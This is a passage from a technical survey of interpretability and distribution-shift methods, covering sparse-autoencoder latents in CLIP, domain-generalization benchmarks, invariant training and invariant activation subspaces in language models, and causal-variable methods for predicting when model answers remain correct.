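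A small drop in score after ablating a latent doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information the latent represents. If two latents both represent the outline of a cow and a later layer uses whichever is larger, removing one may change nothing, even though removing both lowers the score. So it helps to ablate related latents together. Setting a latent to zero can also create activations that no real image produces. As a check, the experimenter can instead replace the latent's value with its value from a random image in the same environment.

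None of this shows how the latents relate to the true label. Latent A could represent grass in two environments full of pastures, and latent B could represent horns that are usually out of view in the second environment. To check, the experimenter needs labelled images in which the background is not the usual one for the animal. If A represents grass, removing it should reduce errors on horses in pastures and increase errors on cows in pastures.

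### Which parts of the image activate a latent

Interpreting an ablation also requires knowing what the latent represents. A common approach is to look at the patches where it is most active, but attention moves information between patches, so the content that activates it may be elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP latent named "Despair". In one image, it was most active on a patch of background floor, but a pile of spilled pills activated it. The latent responded only when the image also contained a frowning face.

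Causal Feature Explanation, a method from Han and colleagues, starts from a latent's activation and works backwards through the encoder to score each image patch by its contribution. They trained an SAE for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 on 500 million patches from ImageNet, then checked the scores with an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and adds patches of the original one by one. Adding the patches with the highest contribution scores first restored the latent's activation faster than starting with the patches where the latent was most active. This held across the layers, with a modest gain even for latents active on the object they represent.

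Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Latents that were active away from their evidence were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% of the sample in layer 22. That figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points because the sample is small. They also acknowledge that the judgments are subjective.

The contribution scores are calculated without intervening. Only the insertion test changes the image, and it shows a few patches on a blank background, which looks unlike any photograph. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), which appears to continue this work, renames the method "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation" and describes its findings as "attributional evidence". The distinction between where a latent is active and what evidence it depends on still matters for selection. A latent that is active on grass may depend on the cow's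 head, so an analyst who deletes it as a background feature could remove information about the animal.

### Describing a latent by steering

Another approach is to add a latent to an image that contains nothing and observe what the model describes. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave a vision-language model a white image and changed the activations h at every position of one layer in the image encoder:

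h ← h + α · d_j,

where d_j is the direction of latent j and α sets the strength. The language model then described the image. The experiments used SAEs with 8,192 latents for the image encoders of two models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B.

To score a description, the researchers generated images from it and tested whether the latent was more active on these than on random ImageNet photographs. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance:

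| Basis of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Five most activating images, with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Those images plus steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone gave the worst descriptions, but adding it to the usual method improved the results. As controls, Ferrando and colleagues steered with random vectors of the same length and with the directions of other latents. Both controls did substantially worse, so the descriptions depend on the particular direction, not just the prompt.

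Steering is most useful for background latents. In one example, the language model described a bird on a flowering branch when given the most activating images, but branches and berries under steering. The researchers examined the 300 latents for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active region. For InternVL3, 125 of these (42%) got a background description from steering but an animal description from the images with heatmaps. When the researchers hid the inactive patches instead of using heatmaps, the number fell to 19. The 42% doesn't estimate the rate across all latents, because these 300 were chosen for their large differences. Hiding inactive patches can also remove the evidence needed to describe a latent, as the "Despair" latent shows.

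Such mistakes could affect a selection on Waterbirds. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) identifies CLIP latents that represent land and water backgrounds in that dataset. An analyst might name one of these latents after the birds in its most activating images and keep it as an animal feature. Steering can correct the name, but it doesn't test how the latent relates to the label in any environment.

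### Repeating an ablation with another dictionary

An ablation uses latents from one SAE, and another training run may not find the same ones. Li therefore tested whether removing a latent's closest counterpart in another SAE has the same effect. The experiment pairs latents by the similarity of their directions and ablates each one separately. If δ and δ′ are the resulting changes in the encoder's output, the error is

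ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²,

with both sums over the same images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. This is a fairly loose standard, because a counterpart whose effect has the same direction but only half the size still passes. In the invented table, a drop of 2.0 in the cow score could become 1.0.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. DINOv2 is an image encoder trained without text, and SigLIP is the relative of CLIP mentioned earlier.

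| Encoder and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

The controls show that these passes are not due to chance. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random directions. Shuffling the counterparts among the trained latents also produced no passes in 4,608 pairs.

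Pairs of latents with similar directions did not always pass the test. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had cosine similarities above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions, but 208 of them failed. Such a pair can fail because its two latents can add the same direction to different parts of an image.

A faster test compares what the two latents add at the edited layer, without running the later layers. It gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it took 0.01 seconds per pair, versus 1.08 seconds for the full test. Li devised it after seeing the main results, but it also worked well on new images and a second sample of latents. It still made some mistakes. For example, one pair passed the faster test with an error of 0.18 but failed the full test with an error of 0.45.

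The experiments did not compare environments, and object annotations covered too few latents to show whether matched latents keep their meaning. An analyst can combine the two checks by repeating the ablation in each environment with several SAEs. If ablating latent A's counterparts in the other SAEs produces drops similar to A's 2.0 and 1.9, the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of one dictionary.

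### Testing in an environment left out of the selection

Interventions show what a model uses, but measuring how well it works requires held-out data. In leave-one-environment-out testing, the analyst sets one environment aside, uses the others to select features and train the model, then measures accuracy on the one left out. The analyst repeats this for each environment and has to redo the feature selection each time, because if the invariance test has already compared all four camera locations, none of them is unseen.

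The test environment must also not be used for tuning. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows the common practice of reserving 20% of each training domain for validation and choosing the version of the model with the highest average accuracy on that data. Tuning on the test environment can make noise look like an improvement. Suppose 20 settings of a method all have a true accuracy of 70%, but their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the 20 will then score about 73.7% on average.

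Validation on the training domains can favour a spurious cue that works in all of them. The analyst can instead hold out one training domain for tuning and train on the rest. But PACS has only four domains, so using one for testing and one for tuning leaves two for training.

Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier fails completely on one group. For example, a classifier that uses only the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images but wrong on every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. An average also doesn't show how much accuracy differs between environments, so *DGSAM* (2025) reports the standard deviation across test domains as well as the average that the DomainBed protocol requires.

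### Ordinary training as the baseline

A method that selects invariant features should at least outperform ordinary training on the pooled data (empirical risk minimization, or ERM). In 2020, DomainBed showed that many methods did not clearly beat ERM. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets and traced most earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

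*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reproduces the published PACS results. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the methods on each domain left out of training. GroupDRO focuses training on the environment with the highest loss, and CORAL makes the correlations among features similar across domains.

| Method | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
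| ERM | 84.7 | 80.8 | 97.2 | 79.3 | 85.5 |
| IRM | 84.8 | 76.4 | 96.7 | 76.1 | 83.5 |
| GroupDRO | 83.5 | 79.1 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 84.4 |
| CORAL | 88.3 | 80.0 | 97.5 | 78.8 | 86.2 |

CORAL was slightly better than ERM on average, mainly because of its result on art. IRM was 2 points worse.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, made a similar comparison starting from CLIP. All methods used the same OpenCLIP model and five of the DomainBed datasets. They also split the test images at a cosine similarity of 0.21 between each image and its correct class name, measured before fine-tuning. For this split, they discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text.

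| Method | All images (%) | High initial similarity (%) | Low initial similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Averaging weights during training | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) scored 6 points lower than unchanged CLIP, so it isn't enough for a CLIP-based method to beat ERM. Making features more alike across domains, as CORAL does, didn't help. CLIPood, which keeps the model close to the original CLIP, did much better, but reached only 57.1% on images with low initial similarity. On such images from Terra Incognita, it scored 19.9%, compared with 83.2% for a model whose training included the test domain.

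Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit features CLIP learned in pretraining instead of learning new general ones. However, low similarity can also mean that an image is difficult, and it was more common when the object was small, except in Terra Incognita.

A method's measured advantage can depend heavily on the baseline. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of roughly 2 to 4 points over other methods on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home when the image encoder stays frozen. The advantage disappeared when the encoder was fine-tuned on PACS with photographs held out for testing, where the new method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. This test covered only one domain, which was easy and so left little room for a difference.

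### When CLIP has already seen the new style

CLIP's web-scale training data may include millions of sketches, so leaving sketches out of fine-tuning does not make them new to the model. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this overlap. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At least 7.9% of a collection of 200 million web images were renditions. The share was still at least 6.4% in a version from which earlier researchers had removed images very similar to the test sets, so removing near-duplicates does not remove all the images that share a test set's style.

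The researchers then trained small CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind:

| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

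The model trained only on photographs was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on random web images. It was slightly more accurate on photographs, so it was not worse overall. For most rendition test sets, the ratio of the two models' accuracies stayed near 0.4 for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger training sets but did not test it. The photograph-only model still recognised some renditions, so CLIP can generalise to a new style, but much less than standard benchmarks suggest.

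*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* tries to make an existing CLIP model forget the DomainNet images instead of retraining on selected images. It fine-tunes the encoder until a classifier can't distinguish them from random noise, while still training the encoder on 595,000 captioned images. Compared with the same training without forgetting, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.0% on clip art and from 57.2% to 45.5% on sketches. It also fell from 80.7% to 73.3% on DomainNet's photographs, and from 49.7% to 45.5% on average across 33 other datasets. The procedure damaged more than the model's knowledge of particular styles, so retraining on selected images is the cleaner experiment.

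More varied training data can help with styles the model has not seen in training. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP on chosen combinations of domains and classes. Greater diversity improved accuracy on unseen domains, but some domains remained difficult, and including a domain in training did not always help with classes missing from that domain's training data.

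Pretraining overlap affects how to interpret invariance tests as well as benchmark scores. A latent may have the same relation to "dog" in photographs and sketches because CLIP learned from both. The latent is then useful for those two styles, but its stability is weak evidence that the relation would hold in, for example, thermal images. A stricter test would use images that pretraining is unlikely to have covered, such as private medical scans or pictures from wildlife cameras with a new type of sensor. PACS is a poor choice for this test because the unmodified CLIP model in the comparison by Teterwak and colleagues already classified 97% of PACS images correctly.

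## Finding invariant directions in language models

Overlap with pretraining is an even bigger problem for language models, because their training text covers most of the sources that an analyst could use as environments. But text, unlike photographs, needs no annotation. A language model learns to predict a missing or following word, and the text itself supplies the true label, so an analyst can compare the relation between context and word across environments.

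### What can serve as an environment

Researchers have used at least four kinds of environment for text:

| Environments | Example | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source corpora | Encyclopedia articles and film subtitles | A false claim that appears in every source |
| Paraphrases | Two wordings of the same question | A cue that every rewrite keeps, such as a person's name |
| Languages | English and Farsi articles | Separate rules for each language, if the model recognises the language |
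| Described populations | A prompt about patients who smoked for decades | An error that the model repeats for every population |

When many documents repeat a falsehood, it becomes a likely continuation for a model trained on them, and more text of the same kind only reinforces it. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) therefore argues for judging a statement by whether it stays the same across relevant changes of environment. Comparing sources in this way helps only if they are independent. If journalists and forum users copied a wrong date from an encyclopedia, the date will be the same in all three sources.

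Paraphrases serve the same purpose as paired edits of photographs: they test whether a value stays stable when the wording changes. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats different wordings of the same intent as IRM environments. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses the term "environment" more loosely, applying it to categories of reasoning errors to interpret why training on varied wrong solutions can improve generalisation.

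### One body and several heads

In *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021), Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues made an early attempt to bring IRM-style training to language models. They divide a model into a body φ, which turns the context into a representation, and a head, which scores every word in the vocabulary. These correspond to the representation and the classifier in IRM. They adapt a training schedule from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) instead of adding a penalty to the loss.

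Each of the n environments has its own head w_e, which starts as a copy of the pretrained head. The model always predicts with the average of all the heads:

ŷ = softmax((1/n) · Σ_e w_e(φ(x))).

Training then repeats three steps, taking the environments in turn:

1. Take a batch of text from environment e.
2. Predict the missing words with all the heads together and compute the usual loss.
3. Update the body and the head w_e, leaving the other heads unchanged.

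Training updates each head to make the average head fit that head's environment better. The heads stop changing only when none of them can lower the loss in its own environment, and the average head is then optimal in all environments, as IRM requires.

The schedule may never reach that point. If the heads are linear, their average is a single linear head. With n environments, a plain gradient step of size η on one head moves this average by η/n² times the loss gradient with respect to the average. Over a full round, the average head moves as it would in ordinary training on all the environments, only in smaller steps. With two environments, it would learn at a quarter of the usual rate. This match with ordinary training is not exact in the experiments, because the models have a nonlinear layer in the head and common optimisers rescale each head's steps. Peyrard and colleagues did not include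 ordinary training with a slower head as a baseline, though it would be a useful one.

### What the experiments found

The researchers continued training DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two small models that fill in missing words. The main measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better.

In the first experiment, one environment contained clean Wikipedia articles and the other contained articles with all their HTML code. The test used clean text. Two baselines also had one head per environment. In one, each head predicted alone, and in the other, the heads predicted together but all learned from every batch.

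| Further training | DistilBERT perplexity | RoBERTa perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.43 | 6.71 |
| Ordinary | 4.71 | 3.93 |
| Heads predict alone | 4.65 | 3.74 |
| Heads predict together, all updated | 4.66 | 3.79 |
| Invariant schedule | 4.43 | 3.66 |

The invariant schedule did best, but most of the improvement came from further training of any kind.

The second experiment used ordinary text as one environment and text with gendered words such as "he" and "she" swapped as the other. If "doctor" is associated with "he" in the first, it is associated with "she" in the second, so a stable predictor should give both pronouns the same probability. The bias score is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when the model is certain of one word. DistilBERT started at 0.39. When the swapped text was a quarter the size of the original text, ordinary training lowered the score to 0.372 and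 the invariant schedule lowered it to 0.309. With equal amounts of each text, the score was 0.308 with ordinary training and 0.309 with the invariant schedule.

The schedule therefore made balanced data unnecessary for DistilBERT, but it did not remove the bias, since a score of 0.309 corresponds to preferring one word by more than four to one. For RoBERTa with the smaller amount of swapped text, the ensemble that updated all its heads scored 0.291 and the invariant schedule scored 0.290, so updating the heads in turn made almost no difference.

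The third experiment used 11 domains from the Pile, a large text collection, as training environments. Compared with ordinary training, the invariant schedule lowered DistilBERT's perplexity from 31.5 to 30.3 on new domains and from 26.0 to 20.3 on the training domains. Ignoring domain-specific cues should help more on new domains than on familiar ones, so the larger gain on the training domains suggests that much of the benefit has another source, such as less overfitting.

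Peyrard and colleagues also trained a multilingual model with English and Farsi Wikipedia as the two environments. Perplexity fell from 14.56 to 6.44, although the languages share almost no words. The researchers suggest that the model's body may have learned to recognise each language and treat it separately, much as an image model could recognise a camera location from its background. They compared the result only with the model before training, so ordinary training on the same articles might have lowered perplexity just as much.

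### Later training methods

Peyrard and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently. Nobody seems to have directly replicated their work on a larger model, and the closest later test changes both the environments and the training method. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) used GPT-4.5 to rewrite reasoning problems as mathematical, medical, legal and scientific problems with the same logical structure. They then trained Llama 2 7B on worked solutions. For each parameter, the method averages the gradients from the four subjects and multiplies the average by exp(−0.5 · V), where V is the variance of those gradients. This shrinks updates for parameters whose gradients differ between subjects.

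On one reasoning benchmark, accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best alternative. The multiplier's contribution is less clear, because its effect depends on the scale of the gradients. If a parameter's gradient is 3 in two subjects and 1 in the other two, the variance is 1 and the multiplier reduces the update by 39%. If the gradients are 0.03 and 0.01, the relative difference between subjects is the same, but the reduction is only 0.005%. Unless the training code rescales the gradients, the multiplier may barely change the updates for most parameters.

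### Separating meaning from wording

Instead of retraining a model, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, look for directions in its activations that respond to meaning but not to wording. Like the CLIP projection of Song and colleagues, the method measures how edits shift a representation, but it also uses edits that are supposed to change the meaning. It works as follows:

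1. Start with a sentence, such as "What is the official language of France?" Write paraphrases of it, and also sentences with other meanings, such as a question about France's currency or about a South American river.
2. Record the activation vector z at the last token of each sentence in a given layer, and subtract the vector of the original sentence. This gives a difference Δz for each rewrite.
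3. Average the matrices ΔzΔzᵀ, separately for each kind of rewrite. Call the result S_sp for the meaning-preserving rewrites and S_sc for the meaning-changing ones. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀS_sp v is then the average squared shift that paraphrases cause along v.
4. Solve S_sc v = λ(S_sp + εI)v. Each solution v has a value λ, which is large if changes of meaning move the activations along v much more than paraphrases do. The small number ε prevents division by zero.
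5. Take the k solutions with the largest λ and convert them into directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, which form the columns of U. The solutions are not generally at right angles, and UUᵀ is a projection only if the columns are.
6. Split each activation vector into UUᵀz, called the invariant component, and the remainder, called the nuisance component.

For an invented example with two directions, let S_sc = diag(4, 1) and S_sp = diag(1, 2), with negligible ε. Along the first axis, the average squared shift is 4 for changes of meaning and 1 for paraphrases, so λ = 4/1 = 4. Along the second axis, λ = 1/2 = 0.5. The solutions are the two axes, which are already at right angles. If k = 1, the method keeps the first axis and projects (3, 2) onto (3, 0). If a paraphrase moves the activations to (3, 4), their projection is still (3, 0).

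"Invariant" here only means that a direction's value is stable, so an invariant direction can still encode a spurious cue. Suppose a model judges whether film reviews are positive, and one director's films happen to get good reviews in the training data. Paraphrases of a review keep the director's name, while edits that change the meaning may replace it. A direction that encodes the name can therefore have a large λ.

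The researchers also used few rewrites, estimating the subspace for each starting sentence from ten paraphrases and ten changes of meaning. In a model with 4,096 activation coordinates, ten paraphrases cause no shift in at least 4,086 dimensions. In those dimensions, λ is the squared shift from changes of meaning divided by ε. If ε is 0.0001, a squared shift of 1 gives a λ of 10,000, compared with 4 in the example. The method therefore strongly favours directions in which these ten paraphrases happened to cause no shift, so testing on other paraphrases is essential. Ten changes of meaning also produce at most ten non-zero values of λ, so the paper's usual setting of k = 32 leaves at least 22 directions undetermined by the data.

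### Swapping the invariant component

Dasgupta and colleagues applied the method to 1,400 groups of sentences and nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used half of the rewrites to find the directions and the other half for testing. In the one Llama example they show layer by layer, the largest λ generally increased with depth, and meaning and wording were most clearly separated in the middle and late layers. Activations often grow with depth, which alone can increase λ if ε stays fixed, so they divide each λ by the total for its layer before comparing layers.

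To see whether the model uses these directions, they replaced one component of a sentence's activations with the same component from a donor sentence. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. The table gives the range of average results across the nine models:

| Donor sentence | KL after swapping the invariant component | KL after swapping the nuisance component |
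|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 | 0.118–0.149 |
| Different meaning, same group | 0.337–0.427 | 0.109–0.138 |
| Different group | 0.974–0.991 | 0.014–0.105 |

Within a group, swapping in the invariant component from a donor with a different meaning changed the output 8 to 10 times as much as swapping it in from a paraphrase. Swapping the nuisance component showed no such difference, but when the donor was a paraphrase, it changed the output about three times as much as swapping the invariant component did. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the nuisance component probably still contains some information about meaning.

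### How much of the effect comes from the selection

The method selects directions along which changes of meaning move the activations a lot and paraphrases move them little. Larger movements usually change the output more, so some of the contrast in the table would appear even if the model were equally sensitive to every direction. In the two-direction example, swapping the first coordinate moves the activations by a squared distance that is four times as large for a change of meaning as for a paraphrase. For small movements, KL divergence grows roughly with squared distance, so it would also be about four times as large. Testing on new rewrites doesn't remove this effect, because rewrites of the same kind tend to shift the activations in similar ways.

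The results for different groups suggest that the effect of a swap depends heavily on how far it moves the activations. For one group in Llama 3 8B, only 1.3% of the squared distance between group averages lay outside the invariant subspace, so swapping the invariant component moved the activations about 78 times as far, in squared distance, as swapping the nuisance component. The KL divergence was only about 14 times as large (0.986 versus 0.072), so the nuisance component had the larger effect relative to squared distance. This comparison is rough because it uses group averages and because KL divergence may level off for large movements, but it shows that the raw KL divergences aren't enough to conclude that the model is especially sensitive to the invariant directions.

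A better control would scale all the swaps to the same length and include random directions. Dasgupta and colleagues compare their subspace with two alternatives, including the directions of greatest variance, but only in other tests. The size of the effect is also uncertain. For Mistral 7B at layer 3, the average KL divergence after swapping the invariant component is 0.183 in one analysis but 0.0018 in another, which used donors with a different meaning.

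KL divergence also doesn't show whether the output changed in the right way. In one of the paper's reasoning problems, Maya lives in Brookfield, Brookfield is in Canada, and the model has to name the country Maya lives in. If the donor places Brookfield in France, the swap should make "France" more likely. On 200 such problems, swapping the invariant component gave a KL divergence of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the nuisance component. The probability of the donor's answer would show whether the swap transferred the intended meaning.

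### Invariant causal prediction on a model's answers

A language model can also describe its environments itself. Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, estimated the correlations implied by a model's answers for several patient populations, then applied ICP. They studied chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and multiple sclerosis. Their main model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025.

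Asking the model for correlations directly gave answers that varied widely between attempts, so each question instead describes three invented patients. It gives one measurement, such as lung capacity, for all three, and a second, such as exposure to air pollution, only for patient 3. The model then picks which of patients 1 and 2 is more similar to patient 3. If the second measurement affects the choice, the answers imply that the two measurements are related.

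A logistic regression gives each measurement a coefficient for how strongly it affects the choice. The researchers divide the second coefficient by the first, repeat the questions with the two measurements swapped, and multiply the two ratios. The square root of the product, with the sign of the ratios, is the estimated correlation. For example, ratios of 0.5 and 0.72 give a correlation of 0.6.

This estimate is probably too small. In the paper's model of how the answers arise, indirect evidence from the second measurement counts for less than the direct measurement, and this reduction does not cancel out. If the indirect evidence counts half as much in both versions of the question, a true correlation of 0.6 gives two ratios of 0.3, and so an estimate of 0.3.

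The environments are short descriptions in the prompt. For COPD, they describe long-term smokers, city residents exposed to polluted air, and patients from an obesity clinic in a rural area. In each environment, the researchers convert the correlations into regression slopes and use a Wald test to check whether the slopes are the same in all three. ICP then returned five links. The last column shows whether each link remains after dividing the 5% significance level by the nine outcomes tested:

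| Link in the model's answers | p-values of accepted sets | Remains after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking → transfer of gas from lungs to blood | 0.720 | yes |
| Fine particles in the air → total lung capacity | 0.052, 0.061 | no |
| Body mass index → airway resistance | 0.056 | no |
| Volume of certain brain lesions → disability | 0.579, 0.183, 0.052 | no |
| A protein in the blood → hand dexterity | 0.539 | yes |

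A stricter significance level removes links because the test then accepts more sets, which may have no predictor in common. The links for lung capacity and airway resistance are especially sensitive to the level. They disappear at 3%, because the test then also accepts smoking alone, and at 7%, because it then rejects every set.

The larger problem is that Kabus and colleagues tested only non-empty sets. As in the cow example, ICP can return a cause only if it rejects the empty set. Their test compares only slopes. The empty set has none, so it would pass automatically, and ICP would return no cause for any outcome. To test the empty set, the researchers would also have to check whether the model predicts different average outcomes for different populations.

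Standardised slopes can also change when the causal effect does not. Suppose that in two populations an outcome equals its cause plus noise of variance 1. If the variance of the cause is 1 in the first population and 4 in the second, the standardised slope rises from 0.71 to 0.89. The prompts state only averages, but the model may still represent some populations as more varied than others.

Even a sound test of this kind would examine relations in the model's answers, not its internal features. Kabus and colleagues do not use activations, and they note that the correlations are implied by the model rather than measured in patients. An error repeated throughout the medical literature could produce answers that are just as stable across populations. To test an internal feature, an experimenter would have to find a direction that represents smoking, for example, and change it while the model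 answers questions about each population.

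## Predicting and correcting language models under shift

Researchers have located and changed such directions for simpler tasks, where they know in advance which steps lead to the right answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used these directions to predict whether a model's answers would still be right after the input changed. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose features by intervening on them in one environment and then tested them in others, so the results show how well a feature's causal role inside the model predicts its robustness.

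### Locating a causal variable

The method starts from a high-level model, a short causal description of how to solve the task. For example, the PriceTag task is to decide whether a price lies between two bounds. Its high-level model has two intermediate variables, P and Q. P is true if the price is above the lower bound, Q is true if it is below the upper bound, and the answer is "yes" if both are true. Huang and colleagues took these high-level models from earlier research.

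An interchange intervention uses two inputs, called the base and the source, to test where the language model represents a variable such as P. Suppose the base asks whether $1 lies between $2 and $8, and the source asks whether $6 lies between $4 and $9. In the base, P is false and Q is true, so the answer is "no". If P took its value from the source, P would be true, and the high-level model would answer "yes".

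The experimenter runs the language model on both inputs and replaces part of the base's activations:

r_new = (I − UUᵀ) r_base + UUᵀ r_source.

As before, the columns of U span the candidate subspace. If U picks out the first of two coordinates, then r_base = (3, 2) and r_source = (5, 7) give r_new = (5, 2). The language model continues its computation from r_new. If the subspace represents P, the model's answer should change from "no" to "yes".

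Distributed Alignment Search uses gradient descent to adjust U so that the swap makes the high-level model's answer as probable as possible across many pairs. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, all made from questions that the language model had answered correctly. Dasgupta and colleagues swap components in the same way, but they choose their subspace for its stability under paraphrase rather than for its effect on the answer.

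### Counterfactual simulation

Suppose the prices are now in pounds and the model answers "yes" to a new question. Counterfactual simulation checks whether that answer fits the variables located earlier:

1. Run the model on the new question and record its activations in the subspace for P.
2. Copy them into a question in the original format that the model answered correctly. Leave everything outside the subspace, called the background, unchanged.
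3. Work out what the high-level model would answer for this combination. The model's "yes" implies that P is true, so the question about $1 should now also get a "yes".
4. Repeat this with k different base questions and record how often the expected answer appears.

If V is the value in the subspace and B is the background, the average estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)].

For example, if 18 of 20 base questions give the expected answer, the score is 0.9 and the model's answer to the new question is probably right. If only 11 do, the score is 0.55, and the model may have reached its "yes" in some other way. Using many base questions matters because a single one might lead to "yes" whatever the experimenter copies into it. When a task has several variables, the method checks each one separately and treats the others as background.

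The score measures consistency, so it can miss errors. Suppose the model misreads £16 as £6 and wrongly decides that the price is below an upper bound of £9. Copying Q into other questions will then consistently produce the answers expected when Q is true, and the wrong answer will get a high score. Huang and colleagues also allow the experimenter to work out the variable's value from the input instead of from the model's answer. That would catch the misreading, but an experimenter who can do this could often check the answer directly.

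### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation needs k extra runs of the model for each answer. Value probing avoids them by training a linear classifier to distinguish the variable's values within its subspace. In a task about cities, for example, the values are countries. For a new input, the classifier's probability for the most likely value is the predicted chance that the model's answer is right. The classifier learns only from questions that the model answered correctly, so the method needs no examples of errors.

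Huang and colleagues reason that when the model is uncertain, its activations should fall between those for different values, where the classifier has low confidence. They also expect low confidence outside the range of the training data, but a linear classifier doesn't guarantee this. With two values, an input with a log-odds of 2 gets a probability of 0.88, while an unfamiliar input twice as far from the boundary gets 0.98 and so looks even safer.

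### Results on five tasks

The experiments covered five tasks:

- PriceTag: decide whether a price lies between two bounds.
- Indirect object identification (IOI): find the name that appears only once in a sentence.
- RAVEL: name the country of a city.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions.
- UnlearnHP: obey an instruction to reveal no knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

For each task, the researchers made two changes that should not affect the right answer. The changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance.

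One baseline was the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its own output. The other was a correctness probe, a linear classifier that learns from examples of right and wrong answers. It used activations either from the last token of the prompt or from the background. Huang and colleagues also applied this probe to the causal variables. The table covers seven of the ten changes, and gives the best variant for confidence and for counterfactual simulation:

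| Task and condition | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variables | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, original | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| PriceTag, new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| IOI, original | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
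| RAVEL, original | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.924 |
| RAVEL, template in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, example cities from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, original | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, original | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
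| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes. Huang and colleagues report that it raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Confidence predicted better for longer Harry Potter passages, but the variant that scored 0.931 on those passages scored only 0.491 when the researchers rephrased the question.

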